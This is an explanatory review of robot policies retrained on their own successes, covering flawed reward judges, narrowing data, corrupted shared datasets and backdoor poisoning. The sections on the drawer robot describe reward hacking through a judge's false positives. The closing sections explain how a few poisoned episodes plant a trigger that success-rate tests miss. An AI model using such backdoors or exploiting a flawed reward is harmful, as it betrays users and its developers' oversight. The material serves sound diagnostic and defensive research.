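Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy $\pi_0$. If $\beta$ is the strength of that penalty and $r(\tau)$ is the score of an episode $\tau$, the best possible policy under the combined objective is

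$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau) \, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

This is called an exponential tilt. Each kind of episode becomes more or less common according to its score, and a weaker penalty tilts the policy further. When the tilt is slight, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all attempts. For the drawer robot's starting policy, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall. Both outcomes scored far above the average, so the wrong-object failures could still become more common despite scoring lower than the successes.

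After $k$ rounds of filtering at fixed rates, the share of outcome $i$ is proportional to $p_i a_i^k$, which is an exponential tilt with $r = \ln a_i$ and $\beta = 1/k$. Ferbach and colleagues derived the same link to the tilt for their form of selection when each choice is among very many samples. A team that trains its policy only by copying accepted episodes is therefore pushing it towards a reward, even if nobody on the team specified one.

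With stronger optimisation, the highest scores matter most, and success can fall. Luo and colleagues saw this in smaller experiments, where training could only choose among 24 fixed noise patterns to steer a frozen policy. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. In another, successes fell from 10 to 4 and wrong-object failures rose from 14 to 53. These runs resemble the later rounds of the worked example, but the decline is sharper.

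The researchers also made predictions before training on a second task, in which the arm had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so each wrong stack replaced a correct one, and the relevant comparison was between the scores for wrong and correct stacks. Robometer tended to give higher scores to stacks made with the cube from one position, whether that cube was the red one or the decoy.

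The researchers predicted that wrong stacks would increase when a nearly red decoy stood in the favoured position, and the rate rose from 20 to 69 per cent. When the target stood there instead, they predicted no increase, and wrong stacks fell from 18 per cent to zero. In a third arrangement, the decoy stood in the favoured position but was blue in half of the training. They again predicted no increase, because Robometer distinguished blue from red well enough, and wrong stacks again fell from 18 per cent to zero. These results support the explanation more strongly than a fit made afterwards would, because the researchers correctly predicted which arrangement would increase wrong stacks, with the same judge in all three.

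### Checking and repairing the judge

The prediction needs only the starting policy's attempts, so a team can use it as a check before training. The team runs the policy once, sorts the results into successes, wrong-object failures and other failures, and compares the judge's average score for each group. Luo and colleagues needed 120 to 512 attempts for this, compared with 5,040 for a training run. The check was right in all nine of their main simulation studies, and they made seven of those predictions before training. On a real robot, a person could sort the videos by hand. However, somebody has to think of the failure category first. If wrong-object failures are grouped with other failures, the combined average won't reveal their high scores.

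When the check raises a warning, gentler training isn't enough because it only slows the drift. The researchers' main fix was to change the images given to Robometer, the judge. After each simulated attempt, they copied the final scene, moved every object not named in the instruction back to its original position, and rendered the frames again. An attempt that had opened the upper drawer, which the instruction hadn't named, then looked like one that had achieved nothing.

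With this change, success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, about the same as with the true reward. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19 to 82 per cent and wrong stacks disappeared. On the real arm, the repaired policies succeeded 18.3 per cent of the time and opened the wrong drawer 10.8 per cent. Rendering the final scene again without returning the objects did not help, so the gain came from removing the misleading movement.

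The repair requires a simulator that can put objects back, so it cannot be used directly in a loop that learns from real kitchens. A simpler rule, which gives no reward if any other object moves, failed on the drawer task because successful attempts also nudged the neighbouring drawers.

A small extra classifier may be more practical. For their second starting policy, Luo and colleagues trained one on 384 attempts labelled by the simulator and multiplied its output by Robometer's score. Success rose by 15.5 points, and wrong-object failures did not increase. In a real kitchen, people would have to supply those labels, but a few hundred is manageable. Adding more general-purpose judges would probably help less, since they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of nine leading language-model judges whose verdicts together were worth only about two independent votes.

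### Do more accurate judges still produce better policies?

On average, more accurate reward models produce more successful policies. In three simulated manipulation tasks, Lee and colleagues took versions of a reward model from different stages of its training, measured each version's error on held-out attempts, and used each one to train a policy. The reward model's accuracy and the policy's final success rate had a correlation of $r = 0.83$. A team that has to choose between two reward models and knows only their accuracy should take the more accurate one.

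This doesn't conflict with *CriticHack*, because Lee and colleagues recorded how often the trained policies succeeded, not how they failed. By that measure, Robometer also did well on the drawer task, and the perfectly accurate reward did slightly better, as the correlation would suggest. A success rate can't show whether the remaining failures have changed from harmless misses to the robot confidently working on the wrong drawer.

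The reward models in the correlation were also closely related. Most were successive versions of one model that was being trained to judge those same tasks, so their various errors probably shrank together. Two unrelated reward models with equal overall accuracy could make different mistakes, and the correlation doesn't show which would be safer to train on.

Theory also gives imperfect judges some credit. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analysed a simple case in which a model fits a straight-line relationship, generates new data from its own fit, and retrains on the points that a verifier accepts. The verifier accepts points that lie close enough to its own idea of the line, $\theta_c$, which may differ from the truth, $\theta^\star$. Let $e_k$ be the average squared distance between the model's estimate after $k$ rounds and $\theta_c$.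 This distance shrinks according to

$$e_k \le \rho^{2k} e_0 + \text{noise}, \qquad 0 < \rho < 1$$

If the amount of accepted data keeps growing, the noise vanishes and the model ends up at $\theta_c$, whatever the true value is. A stricter verifier only makes it get there sooner. If the verifier has no bias, the model keeps improving. If the bias is small, the model improves at first, because filtering removes random scatter, and then levels off or gets worse. A large bias makes the model worse than it was at the start.

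Their experiments showed that the early gains can be large. An image generator that began with 500 real pictures of digits was retrained for 40 rounds on its own best output, chosen by a judge trained on 60,000 real pictures. Its error score fell to 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on all 60,000. With judges trained on fewer real pictures, the generator stopped improving early or got worse. The improvement came from information in the judge that the generator lacked, and it stopped once the generator had learned all it could from the judge's choices.

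This suggests that a flawed judge can be useful in a robot loop for a few rounds, particularly while the policy is still bad at the task. It doesn't make stopping early a reliable safeguard. In the worked example, success peaked after the second round, when the robot was already opening the wrong drawer 53 per cent of the time.

### An ordinary fault that is also a misspecified reward

Reward misspecification means that the quantity a system learns to increase differs from what its designers wanted. Discussions of the problem in AI safety often feature capable agents that exploit loopholes in their instructions, which is called reward hacking. Egashira and colleagues treat failures caused by systematic false positives as a special case of reward hacking. The drawer robot fits that description because its designers wanted the middle drawer open, but the judge gave high scores to attempts in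 which almost any drawer opened, and training increased those scores.

The filter removes some episodes, and the next policy copies what is left. The policy doesn't need to know that a judge exists, plan a deception or want a higher score, so the fault can appear in a very simple robot. A check for signs of scheming or resistance to control would not find it. Luo and colleagues recommend measuring outcomes independently of the reward. For the drawer robot, that could mean putting a position sensor on every drawer or having a person count how often the wrong one opens.

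## Does a robot trained on its own data cover less and less of the world?

A robot trained on its own data can come to handle fewer situations, even if every success label is correct. It succeeds most often in situations it already handles well, so its successes are less varied than its attempts, and a policy that copies only those successes may narrow further. In simulation, however, policies retrained on their own data have improved over a wider range of situations when their designers kept old data or started episodes from more varied states. There is little evidence from real robots for either outcome.

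Suppose from here on that the labels are perfect, so that any loss of variety must have another cause.

### Easy starts crowd out hard ones

Suppose half the drawers the robot meets have bar handles, which it opens 90 per cent of the time, and half have recessed grips, which it opens 10 per cent of the time. In 1,000 attempts, it opens 450 drawers with bar handles and 50 with recessed grips. Filtered behaviour cloning trains only on these successes, so drawers with recessed grips make up 10 per cent of the training data instead of half. The arithmetic is the same as for a flawed detector, except that the success rate on each kind of drawer replaces the acceptance rate for each outcome.

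Success rates on real tasks can be just as uneven. In *Mulligan*, Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026) had a robot arm press a rope into two clips. The arm succeeded 17.6 per cent of the time when the rope's path was straightest at the first clip and 2.5 per cent when the bend was sharpest. If it attempted these two cases equally often, the sharpest bend would supply only 12 per cent of the successes.

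The imbalance could grow or shrink, depending on where the next round's episodes start. If the kitchens still supply both kinds of drawer equally, the 50 new successes with recessed grips may help. If they raise the success rate on hard drawers to 50 per cent, and the rate on easy ones is 95 per cent, hard drawers would recover to 34 per cent of the next batch. But a company might send the robot mainly to kitchens where it has worked well. If it chose drawers in proportion to past successes and the success rates did not improve, the share of hard drawers would fall from 10 per cent to 1.2 per cent in the second round and about 0.1 per cent in the third.

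One remedy is to let the robot try again. Grislain, Kappel and colleagues (2026), in *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies*, do this in ORCHID, a practice loop that runs in simulation. ORCHID tries each start up to five times and keeps the first success. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

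With up to five tries at each drawer, the drawer robot would succeed on 41 per cent of the hard drawers and almost all of the easy ones, so hard drawers would make up 29 per cent of the data. Each pair of one hard and one easy drawer would take about 5.2 attempts instead of two.

Retries can't help where the robot never succeeds. In one experiment, Grislain and colleagues started ORCHID with only ten demonstrations of each task. Over ten rounds, success at lifting and pushing blocks rose to as much as 80 per cent. Success at stacking started near zero and stalled, because the robot had no successes to copy.

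### States the robot never reaches and scenes that never change

A policy can record only the states its own actions lead to. If the drawer robot always reaches for a handle from the left, its data will contain no reach from the right, even if that would work better on some drawers.

Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, using policies that have seen as little as one demonstration of a new task. They conclude that a policy trained to copy its own successes doesn't explore enough to become reliable. They instead use reinforcement learning to train a small second network that alters the policy's actions, so the robot can try movements the original policy would rarely or never produce.

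The surroundings limit the data too. A robot that practises on the same four cabinets may record thousands of episodes but only four kinds of handle. A reset routine that always shuts the drawers and parks the arm in the same place makes the data more repetitive, because no episode begins with a drawer half open.

Grislain and colleagues measured how much harm repeated resets can do. ORCHID's main tests use CALVIN, a simulated table with a drawer, a slider, two lights and three blocks, on which an arm can perform 34 tasks. The policy was first trained on 150 human demonstrations per task, and in each round the robot collected another 150 successes per task. ORCHID normally starts two thirds of the new episodes from scenes in which earlier episodes ended, and one third from the simulator's standard resets. For comparison, the researchers also collected the same number of successes using only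 standard resets. In each case, they trained the existing policy for one round on the new data alone.

| Tasks completed in a row | Before practice | After practice from mixed starts | After practice from resets only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 83.9% | 91.2% | 88.5% |
| Three | 51.4% | 69.8% | 47.7% |
| Five | 29.2% | 50.7% | 15.1% |

Practice from resets alone made the robot better at completing one task but nearly halved its chance of completing five in a row. A team that tested single tasks would have seen only the improvement. The first task begins from a standard reset, as the practice did. By the fifth, the robot has moved blocks and opened drawers, so the scene no longer resembles the practice data.

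This is some of the clearest evidence that narrow practice data can damage a policy. Labelling errors can't be the cause, because the simulator supplied the labels. However, the experiment also removed the human demonstrations from that round's training data, and keeping them might have prevented some of the loss.

### What a model loses by copying samples of itself

Variety can also disappear by chance, without any filter. Suppose a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) describes how far to the left or right of a handle the robot begins its reach. We draw 100 samples from it, fit a new Gaussian to them by maximum likelihood, draw 100 samples from the new one, and so on. Maximum likelihood sets the new variance to the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. That mean sits in the middle of the samples, wherever they happen to fall, so the distances come out slightly too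 small. With $n$ samples per generation, the expected variance after $k$ generations is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma_k^2\right] = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^k \sigma_0^2$$

With 100 samples, each generation keeps on average 99 per cent of the previous generation's variance, so about 37 per cent of the original variance is left after 100 generations. A few runs with a large variance pull this average up, and the median run keeps only about 13 per cent. Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$, the usual correction for small samples, stops the average from falling, but the median run still ends with about 36 per cent.

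Rare cases are the most likely to drop out of the data. A kind of drawer that makes up 1 per cent of the robot's work has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in 100 episodes. If it does not appear, a policy that learns only from those episodes will have no example of it.

Robot loops usually run for a few rounds, not 100, and the Gaussian keeps 97 per cent of its variance after three. Chance losses are therefore small for situations the robot records often, but larger for unusual ones. If each round supplies only ten successes with recessed grips, the variance among those reaches would fall to 73 per cent of its original value after three rounds.

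### Replacing old data or keeping it

This kind of decline is called model collapse when it occurs in models trained on the output of earlier models. Shumailov and colleagues made the term widely known in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (*Nature*, 2024). They found that rare content disappears first and that later generations produce much less varied output. In their main experiments, they replaced the old data with the newest model's output in every generation. When they kept a tenth of the original data in a language-model experiment, the damage was much smaller.

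The same year, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues challenged the assumption that new data replaces old. They added each generation's output to the existing data instead. In a simple regression model, the error grows steadily with the number of generations if the data is replaced, but stays below a fixed limit if all the data is kept.

The Gaussian shows why. If we keep every sample and refit to the whole pool, the newest batch is only a fraction $1/j$ of the pool in generation $j$, so its random errors count for less and less. The expected variance becomes

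$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma_k^2\right] = \sigma_0^2 \prod_{j=1}^{k}\left(1-\frac{1}{n\,j^2}\right)$$

and with 100 samples per generation it never falls below 98 per cent of the original.

| Generations | Average variance left if new samples replace old | Average variance left if samples accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 98% |
| 100 | 37% | 98% |

Later work tested conditions closer to those of a working retraining loop. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) let the data accumulate but trained each new model on a subset of fixed size. The models got worse slowly, instead of collapsing or staying stable. A robot team could face the same conditions if its data pool grows every month but its computing budget doesn't. Yi and colleagues found that a model can improve for a while by training on its own output if a good judge selects that output.

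ORCHID compares two versions of its method in a robot simulator. The main version adds each round's successes to the existing data, much as RoboCat's training combined old and new data, and retrains from scratch. The other version, which uses less compute, replaces the data with the latest successes and fine-tunes the existing policy. The table shows the average number of tasks, out of five, that each version completed in a row.

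| Round | Accumulating | Replacing |
|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 2.69 | 2.69 |
| 1 | 3.64 | 3.52 |
| 2 | 4.05 | 3.76 |
| 3 | 4.28 | 3.80 |

The accumulating version kept improving while the replacing version levelled off. But by the third round, the accumulating version used two and a half times as many training updates as the original policy, while the replacing version used only 10 to 20 per cent as many per round. Grislain and colleagues say the short training may explain the plateau, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping earlier data. Still, three rounds of replacement, with mixed starts, caused no collapse.

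Training data can grow more varied even when each round replaces the last, if enough new material comes from outside. *DexFlyWheel* (Zhu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated loop for robot hands that begins with one human demonstration per task. Each round's dataset contains only the latest policy's successes, but the designers keep adding variety. The robot starts with one object, moves on to similar shapes and then to very different ones, while software varies the lighting, tabletops and positions. The loop produced more than 2,000 successful episodes in over 500 scenarios. Policies trained on them succeeded 81.9 per cent of the time on difficult simulated tests and transferred to a real two-armed robot, which lifted objects in 78.3 per cent of trials.

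Keeping all the data can still make hard episodes a smaller share of the training set. Suppose the drawer team has 100 demonstrations, half of them hard episodes with recessed grips, and adds the robot's 500 successes. The number of hard episodes doubles from 50 to 100, but their share drops from 50 to 17 per cent, so most of the training is now on bar handles. As with diluted demonstrations, engineers can sample the hard episodes more often. Kowshik and colleagues also warn that too much old data holds the policy back, while too little lets it overfit to its own recent attempts.

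### Did ORCHID's coverage really grow?

Grislain and colleagues checked directly whether ORCHID's data narrowed. They described each successful episode's starting state by the robot's joint positions, the positions of the blocks and the settings of the lights, slider and drawer. They then compressed these values with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data varies most, and drew the smallest convex outline around all the points. The enclosed area grew from 79.7 for the demonstrations to 85.6, 90.7 and 94.5 over three rounds.

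The rise is weak evidence of wider coverage, because ORCHID's pool only grows. Each round's points include all the earlier ones, so an outline around them can't shrink as long as the compression stays the same. Even if all the new episodes had come from one easy start, the score would have stayed at 79.7. The robot must have succeeded from some states beyond the old boundary for the score to rise, but a few lucky successes at the edges could account for much of the added area.

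The area of the outline also doesn't show how the episodes are distributed inside it. A team could delete most of the episodes from the middle of the cloud, or hard starts could fall from half of the data to a tenth, without changing the area. Two starting states that differ in a way the compression discards may land on the same point. The measure also leaves out how the robot acts, so a policy that had come to use only one grasp could still score high.

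One could find out whether the robot's practice was narrowing by measuring each new batch separately, or by testing every version of the policy from the same set of starts. ORCHID's published results include the second kind of test. On starts absent from the training data, average success over the 34 tasks rose from 89.8 to 95.2 per cent in three rounds, and every category of task improved when the robot was tested on several tasks in a row. These results are better evidence against narrowing than the area is.

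The researchers also found that a low-level controller, the part of the policy that moves the arm, can specialise when it is trained on the robot's own successes. They compared one trained this way with one trained on an equal number of human demonstrations. When both followed goal pictures taken from human recordings, the human-trained controller succeeded 90.0 per cent of the time and the self-trained one 87.6 per cent. With a planner that had also learned from the robot's successes, the self-trained controller did better, completing an average of 2.89 tasks in a row against 2.45. It had adapted to its own planner and become slightly worse at following human plans, which a team might notice only after replacing the planner.

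### Starting the loop with broader behaviour

A policy can practise only what it can already do, so a team might widen the policy's behaviour before practice begins. *Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies* (Kshitiz, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this with demonstrations in which something keeps going wrong. In the real-world version, one person steers the robot while another interferes, for instance by taking a packed item out of its box and putting it back on the table, and the first person has to carry on from there. The policy trains on these recordings after general pretraining and before practising a particular task.

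To measure the difference, the researchers count the distinct transitions in the data, such as moving a cracker box from the large tray to the medium one. In their simulated packing task, the cracker box appears in the same four places in both the ordinary and the disturbed demonstrations, but there are three different moves between those places in the ordinary demonstrations and seven in the disturbed ones. For the same number of recorded hours of real packing, ordinary demonstrations contained 72 distinct transitions and disturbed ones 125. Most of this difference remained when the researchers considered only states found in both datasets, so counting states alone would not have revealed it.

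Practice was much more effective for the broader policy. The team trained both policies with filtered behaviour cloning on five long simulated tasks that were new to them, until each had collected 50 successes per task.

| Demonstrations before practice | Success before practice | Success after practice | Average attempts needed per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.2% | 52.0% | 3,810 |
| Disturbed | 57.6% | 73.2% | 160 |

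Part of this advantage is that a better policy succeeds sooner. Kshitiz and colleagues argue that each success from the broader policy is also more useful for training, and they fitted a curve that supports this. The estimated effect of extra successes was 0.43 for the broader policy (95 per cent interval 0.09 to 0.74) and 0.20 for the other (0.02 to 0.48). The claim is plausible but not settled, because the intervals overlap heavily and there were only five tasks.

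On a real two-armed robot that packs groceries, the broader policy succeeded in 12 of 20 trials before practice and 17 of 20 after, while the ordinary policy succeeded in 4 of 20 both times. The gap between the two policies after practice is far too large to be chance. The broader policy's gain of five trials could be chance, and each policy went through practice only once.

A broader policy can do worse when data is scarce. With the smallest amount of training data, the policy trained on ordinary demonstrations succeeded 16.5 per cent of the time on new simulated tasks, and the broader policy only 6.0 per cent. With larger amounts, the broader policy did better. The kind of variety also matters. The team tried a method that broadens a policy's actions where its demonstrators' choices were uncertain, and it succeeded on new tasks 64.0 per cent of the time, compared with 62.7 per cent for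 ordinary training and 79.2 per cent for the disturbed demonstrations.

### Choosing where each episode begins

Mulligan addresses the cause of the imbalance between easy and hard starts. Ankile and colleagues tested a simulated policy that puts a square nut on a peg, making 50 attempts from each of 80 starting positions. It succeeded 86 per cent of the time overall, but a quarter of the positions accounted for 95 per cent of the failures. The training episodes had started from evenly spread positions, so uneven data hadn't caused this concentration of failures. Some positions were harder, and collecting more data from evenly spread positions would mostly have repeated what the policy could already do.

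After each round of tests, Mulligan therefore starts up to half of the next real-world batch from the exact positions where the policy failed. It fills the rest by repeatedly choosing the possible start that is farthest from every start so far:

$$s_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_{s}\; \min_{y \in P} \lVert s-y \rVert$$

where $P$ contains all the starts already used or chosen. An operator places the objects and takes over when the robot goes wrong. For bad failures, the operator can also go back to the same start and demonstrate the whole task, because a correction shows only how to recover.

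The researchers compared Mulligan with randomly chosen starts on the real robot, using the same number of collection episodes and the same training method for both. They combined the results of blind tests from all rounds.

| Task | Random starts | Mulligan | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a marker in a holder | 34.3% | 46.0% | 11.7 (5 to 19) |
| Putting a nut on a peg | 40.6% | 51.4% | 10.9 (5 to 17) |
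| Pressing a rope into two clips | 11.0% | 17.0% | 6.0 (1 to 11) |

These gains include the effect of the extra whole-task demonstrations. In a simulated experiment without those demonstrations, both parts of the selection rule, covering the space and returning to past failures, improved success. After one round, the success rate was 85.7 per cent with random starts, 89.6 per cent with evenly spread starts, and 92.7 per cent with a mixture of past failures and unexplored starts.

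Hard starts could also make up too much of the data, so in simulation the team limits how strongly the selection can favour them. It measures the distance within which 95 per cent of possible starts have a recorded neighbour, and keeps this no larger than it would be for an evenly spread batch of the same size. This distance increases when a large gap opens in the middle of the recorded starts, unlike the area of an outline around them.

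The method suits tasks whose starting conditions an engineer can list and an operator can set up, such as the position and angle of a nut. It seems harder to use in a kitchen, where the difficulty may come from something nobody has recorded, such as a sticky drawer runner. Ankile and colleagues suggest that a robot without an operator could choose among the situations it happens to meet, or move itself into informative ones. Kowshik and colleagues report that gradually widening the range of resets during unattended practice helped policies handle more starting positions without new demonstrations, although situations that required a new way of handling an object remained difficult.

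### Which measure would reveal a loss?

The studies measure coverage in different ways, and each measure can look healthy while something important disappears.

| Measure | Study | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Area of an outline around successful starts | Grislain and colleagues | Gaps inside the outline, or a falling share of hard starts |
| Number of objects × scenes × positions | Zhu and colleagues | Whether the robot has more than one way of acting |
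| Number of distinct transitions | Kshitiz and colleagues | How often each transition occurs, and anything the chosen categories leave out |
| Distance from possible starts to the nearest recorded one | Ankile and colleagues | Conditions nobody measured, such as lighting or friction |

For a working loop, a simple count may be more useful than any of these. An engineer can sort each new batch by drawer type and compare each type's share of the attempts with its share of the successes. If recessed grips make up half of the attempts but a tenth of the successes, the filter is narrowing the data. If they also make up a smaller share of the attempts than last month, the robot is encountering them less often, and changing the filter won't fix that.

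### Have real robots shown this problem?

There is little published evidence that a real robot's data narrows from round to round. The best measurements of narrow practice data come from simulators, where researchers can restore any starting state. The evidence from physical robots is mostly indirect. In the chess study, for example, Kripner and Straka observed that their policies moved with less variety than the expert or a human operator.

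The grocery-packing robot comes closest to showing a shortcut that survives retraining. Before practice, the policy trained on ordinary demonstrations packed a bag of chips in 11 of 20 trials when told to pack a toy yak. After practice, it dropped or knocked over the hand soap in 12 of 20 trials, and in six of those it went on to pack chewing gum instead. The policy with broader training packed the wrong item in three of 20 trials before practice and in none afterwards.

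Kshitiz and colleagues conclude that the first policy relied on misleading features of the scene and that practice didn't correct this. The counts support that conclusion, but the policy already relied on those features before the loop began. The experiment therefore shows only that training on a robot's own successes can fail to remove a bad habit, not that it can create one. They also cite maps of which parts of the image influenced the policy, but these come from a few selected trials.

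Some simulated results also suggest that a robot's own successes can be poor training data. When Ankile and colleagues added successful stretches of the robot's own attempts to the human recordings, the success rate fell from 85.7 to 82.4 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval for the drop of 0.2 to 6.5 points. The added data may have been too narrow, because the robot mostly succeeds from starts it has already mastered, or the robot's movements may have been clumsier than the human ones. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. In ORCHID, however, copying the robot's own successes helped a great deal, perhaps because the loop retried hard starts, balanced the tasks and began many episodes from unusual scenes.

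The lack of real-world cases may partly reflect how researchers test, because a team that trains and tests a robot within the same narrow range of positions would not see it fail outside that range. According to Ankile and colleagues, several well-known reinforcement learning systems on real robots achieved their best results when objects moved by only a few centimetres between attempts. In a simulated nut-and-peg task, a reinforcement learning method succeeded 84 per cent of the time with a narrow range of starting positions and 0 per cent with a broad one.

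## What happens when corrupted or hostile data enters the shared pool?

Bad recordings regularly enter shared pools by accident, and an attacker can add them on purpose. Researchers at Qwen, Alibaba's AI group, checked nine open robot datasets for the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) and excluded 81 per cent of the episodes in one part of them. An attacker may need far fewer bad episodes to cause failures. In *!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026), Bühler and Schutera added three altered episodes to 320 good ones, and the arm they trained failed whenever its instruction contained a chosen word but otherwise worked about as well as before.

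### Accidents that need no attacker

Suppose someone knocks the drawer robot's camera, or the clocks in its arm and camera drift out of sync. The robot keeps working, and its new episodes may look normal at a glance.

Clock faults are common in open datasets. A command should come just before the movement it causes, or at the same moment. The Qwen team's software shifts the records of commands and movements until they line up as well as possible, then measures how often they change in the same direction. It typically excludes episodes in which they agree less than 60 to 70 per cent of the time. The 81 per cent figure comes from running this check on recordings from one family of arms. *EWAM* (2026) pooled about 3,250 hours of open recordings and found similar misalignment in most of its datasets, usually because sensors had recorded at different rates or out of step.

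Cameras can also shift out of position. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) reports that in tests on a farm of cheap robot arms, the front camera at one station was misaligned for every policy except one. Robots practicing at that station to collect training data would have recorded the same misaligned view.

Wear is harder to see. In *SPACE* (2026), a policy trained on the commands sent to one robot succeeded 98 per cent of the time on that robot but 18 per cent of the time on another of the same model. The researchers suspect that wear, manufacturing differences and details such as cable tension caused the gap. For example, a command that closes a worn gripper just enough may close a new one too far.

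People's habits also get into the data. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer team, 2026) describes policies trained on demonstrations that included pauses and detours like those operators make when the video lags. The policies reproduced about 90 per cent of the extra distance. When detours made up 80 per cent of the demonstrations, the robot took 29 per cent longer to finish. In another test, operators could see a block that the robot's camera could not, and they reached for it with the nearer arm. The policy chose the correct arm half the time, no better than chance. If a customer always steers the drawer robot around a vase outside its camera's view, the policy may learn to make the same detour in kitchens that have no vase.

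Written labels can be corrupted too. *ABot-M0* (2026) reports having to remove empty and garbled instructions from open datasets. When recordings are labelled with the wrong site, the recordings themselves may be fine, but an engineer who later tries to remove a faulty site's data will delete the wrong ones.

### When pooling dilutes a fault and when it spreads it

Suppose one robot in a fleet of 100 records every movement 2 centimetres too far to the left. If all the robots contribute equally and the policy can't tell their recordings apart, a policy trained to minimise squared error learns the average action:

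$$(1-w)\,a + w\,(a+b) = a + wb$$

Here $a$ is the correct action, $b$ is the error and $w$ is the faulty robot's share of the data. With $w = 0.01$, all 100 robots inherit the error, but it shrinks to 0.2 millimetres. If a bad software update shifts every robot's recordings in the same direction, $w$ is 1 and pooling does not reduce the error.

Pooling also fails to dilute the fault if the policy can distinguish recordings by where they were made. If the faulty robot works in the only kitchen with green cabinets, the policy can learn the wrong movement there and the right one everywhere else. The success rate in that kitchen might then fall from 90 per cent to zero, while the fleet's average falls only to 89.1 per cent.

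Errors in what the policy senses don't average out this way. The Maniformer team tested this by adding fixed errors to the recorded joint angles in 100 demonstrations, to mimic badly calibrated arms. They trained policies on four mixtures and had a real two-armed robot pass a test tube between its hands and put it in a rack.

| Demonstrations used in training | Success at the precise part of the task |
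|---|---|
| All correct | 63.3% |
| 25 correct, 75 with errors | 66.7% |
| None correct, errors that cancel out on average | 20.0% |
| None correct, errors that do not cancel out | 26.7% |

Errors in opposite directions didn't help, because the joint readings within each episode still didn't match the arm's real position. The damage was prevented when just a quarter of the data was correct. The two mixtures whose errors don't cancel had 75 episodes in common and differed by 40 points (95 per cent interval about 15 to 59). The team suggests that mixed readings taught the policy to rely more on its cameras.

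A calibration error on the robot running the policy was much worse, and all 30 trials failed. The Maniformer team therefore recommends checking each robot's joint readings in a standard pose before deployment. The experiment used artificial errors and only one task, so other fleets may need more than a quarter of their data to be correct.

### Who can write to the pool?

A fleet's training data may include public datasets, and anyone who contributes to those can influence the fleet without touching a robot. Bühler and Schutera give the example of LeRobot, an open robotics platform whose community collection contained 481 datasets and 22,900 episodes. Contributors record these in many laboratories and homes, and nobody can guarantee that every contributor is honest.

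Hired teleoperators have more direct access. They choose the movements the policy will copy, and a company may employ dozens of them. Customers usually can't edit files, but they arrange the scene, give instructions and may take over the controls. They may also report whether the job succeeded, which affects the success labels.

Someone who takes control of a robot's computer has the most power to corrupt the data, because they can change the images, actions and labels before upload. They could also change the record of which robot made the episode. A company that downloads a pretrained model faces a related risk, because an attacker may have poisoned the model before the company adds any data.

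### Lower performance or a hidden trigger

Some poisoning makes a policy worse at everything. The correct episodes counteract it, so it usually has to make up a large share of the data. Ordinary tests can detect it if performance drops enough.

Poisoned data can also plant a backdoor, which changes the policy's behaviour only when a trigger appears, such as a certain word in the instruction or a mark in the camera image. This can take very little data because the correct episodes don't contain the trigger, so training on them doesn't counteract the altered episodes.

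Ordinary success rates don't reveal a backdoor for a similar reason. Let $s$ be the success rate without the trigger, $s^*$ the rate with it, and $q$ the share of test attempts in which it appears. The measured rate is

$$(1-q)\,s + q\,s^*$$

If nobody on the test team knows the trigger, $q$ is probably zero and the result is $s$. Running 10,000 trials instead of 100 would measure $s$ more precisely but wouldn't reveal $s^*$.

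### What the poisoning experiments found

In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025), Kalra, Datta and colleagues altered some of the camera images used to train a simulated racing car by behaviour cloning, but left the recorded actions correct. Bühler and Schutera trained a real SO-101 arm to pick up a toy brick and place it on a square. They started from smolVLA, a small, openly released vision-language-action model, and compared policies trained with zero, one and three altered episodes.

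| Study | Share of data altered | Ordinary performance | Behaviour with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalra and colleagues, simulated car | 2.31% | Score of 839, against 841 without poisoning | Chose to accelerate 96% of the time, against 31% without poisoning |
| Bühler and Schutera, real arm, one episode | 0.3% | About 50% success | 6.7% success, against 27.8% without poisoning |
| Bühler and Schutera, real arm, three episodes | 0.9% | About 50% success | 0% success |

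With three altered episodes, the arm moved to a fixed position and stayed there. With one altered episode, it still moved towards the brick but rarely completed the task. Its predicted movements were about as close to recorded human movements as before, even when the trigger was present, so a test that only compared predictions with recordings would have missed the fault.

The effect of poisoning one episode is smaller than it first looks, because the trigger was an unfamiliar word that lowered even the unpoisoned policy's success from about 50 to 27.8 per cent. With the trigger present, the unpoisoned policy succeeded in 25 of 90 trials and the poisoned one in 6 of 90, which is still a large drop. Performance without the trigger was measured in only 30 trials per policy, with a margin of error of about 18 points either way, so poisoning could also have done some general harm that went undetected.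 The study used only one task, one trigger and one kind of robot arm.

It is unclear whether a larger pool would give more protection. One per cent of LeRobot's community collection would be about 230 episodes. But Bühler and Schutera cite a study of language models in which about 250 poisoned samples were enough to backdoor models of very different sizes. If robot policies also need a roughly fixed number of altered episodes, adding good data will do little to prevent a backdoor.

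Larger policies can also carry backdoors. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) altered 1 per cent of the data, and one of their models still succeeded at 95.2 per cent of ordinary simulated tasks. The attacker they assume also controls the training, so the result is more relevant to downloaded models than to contributed episodes.

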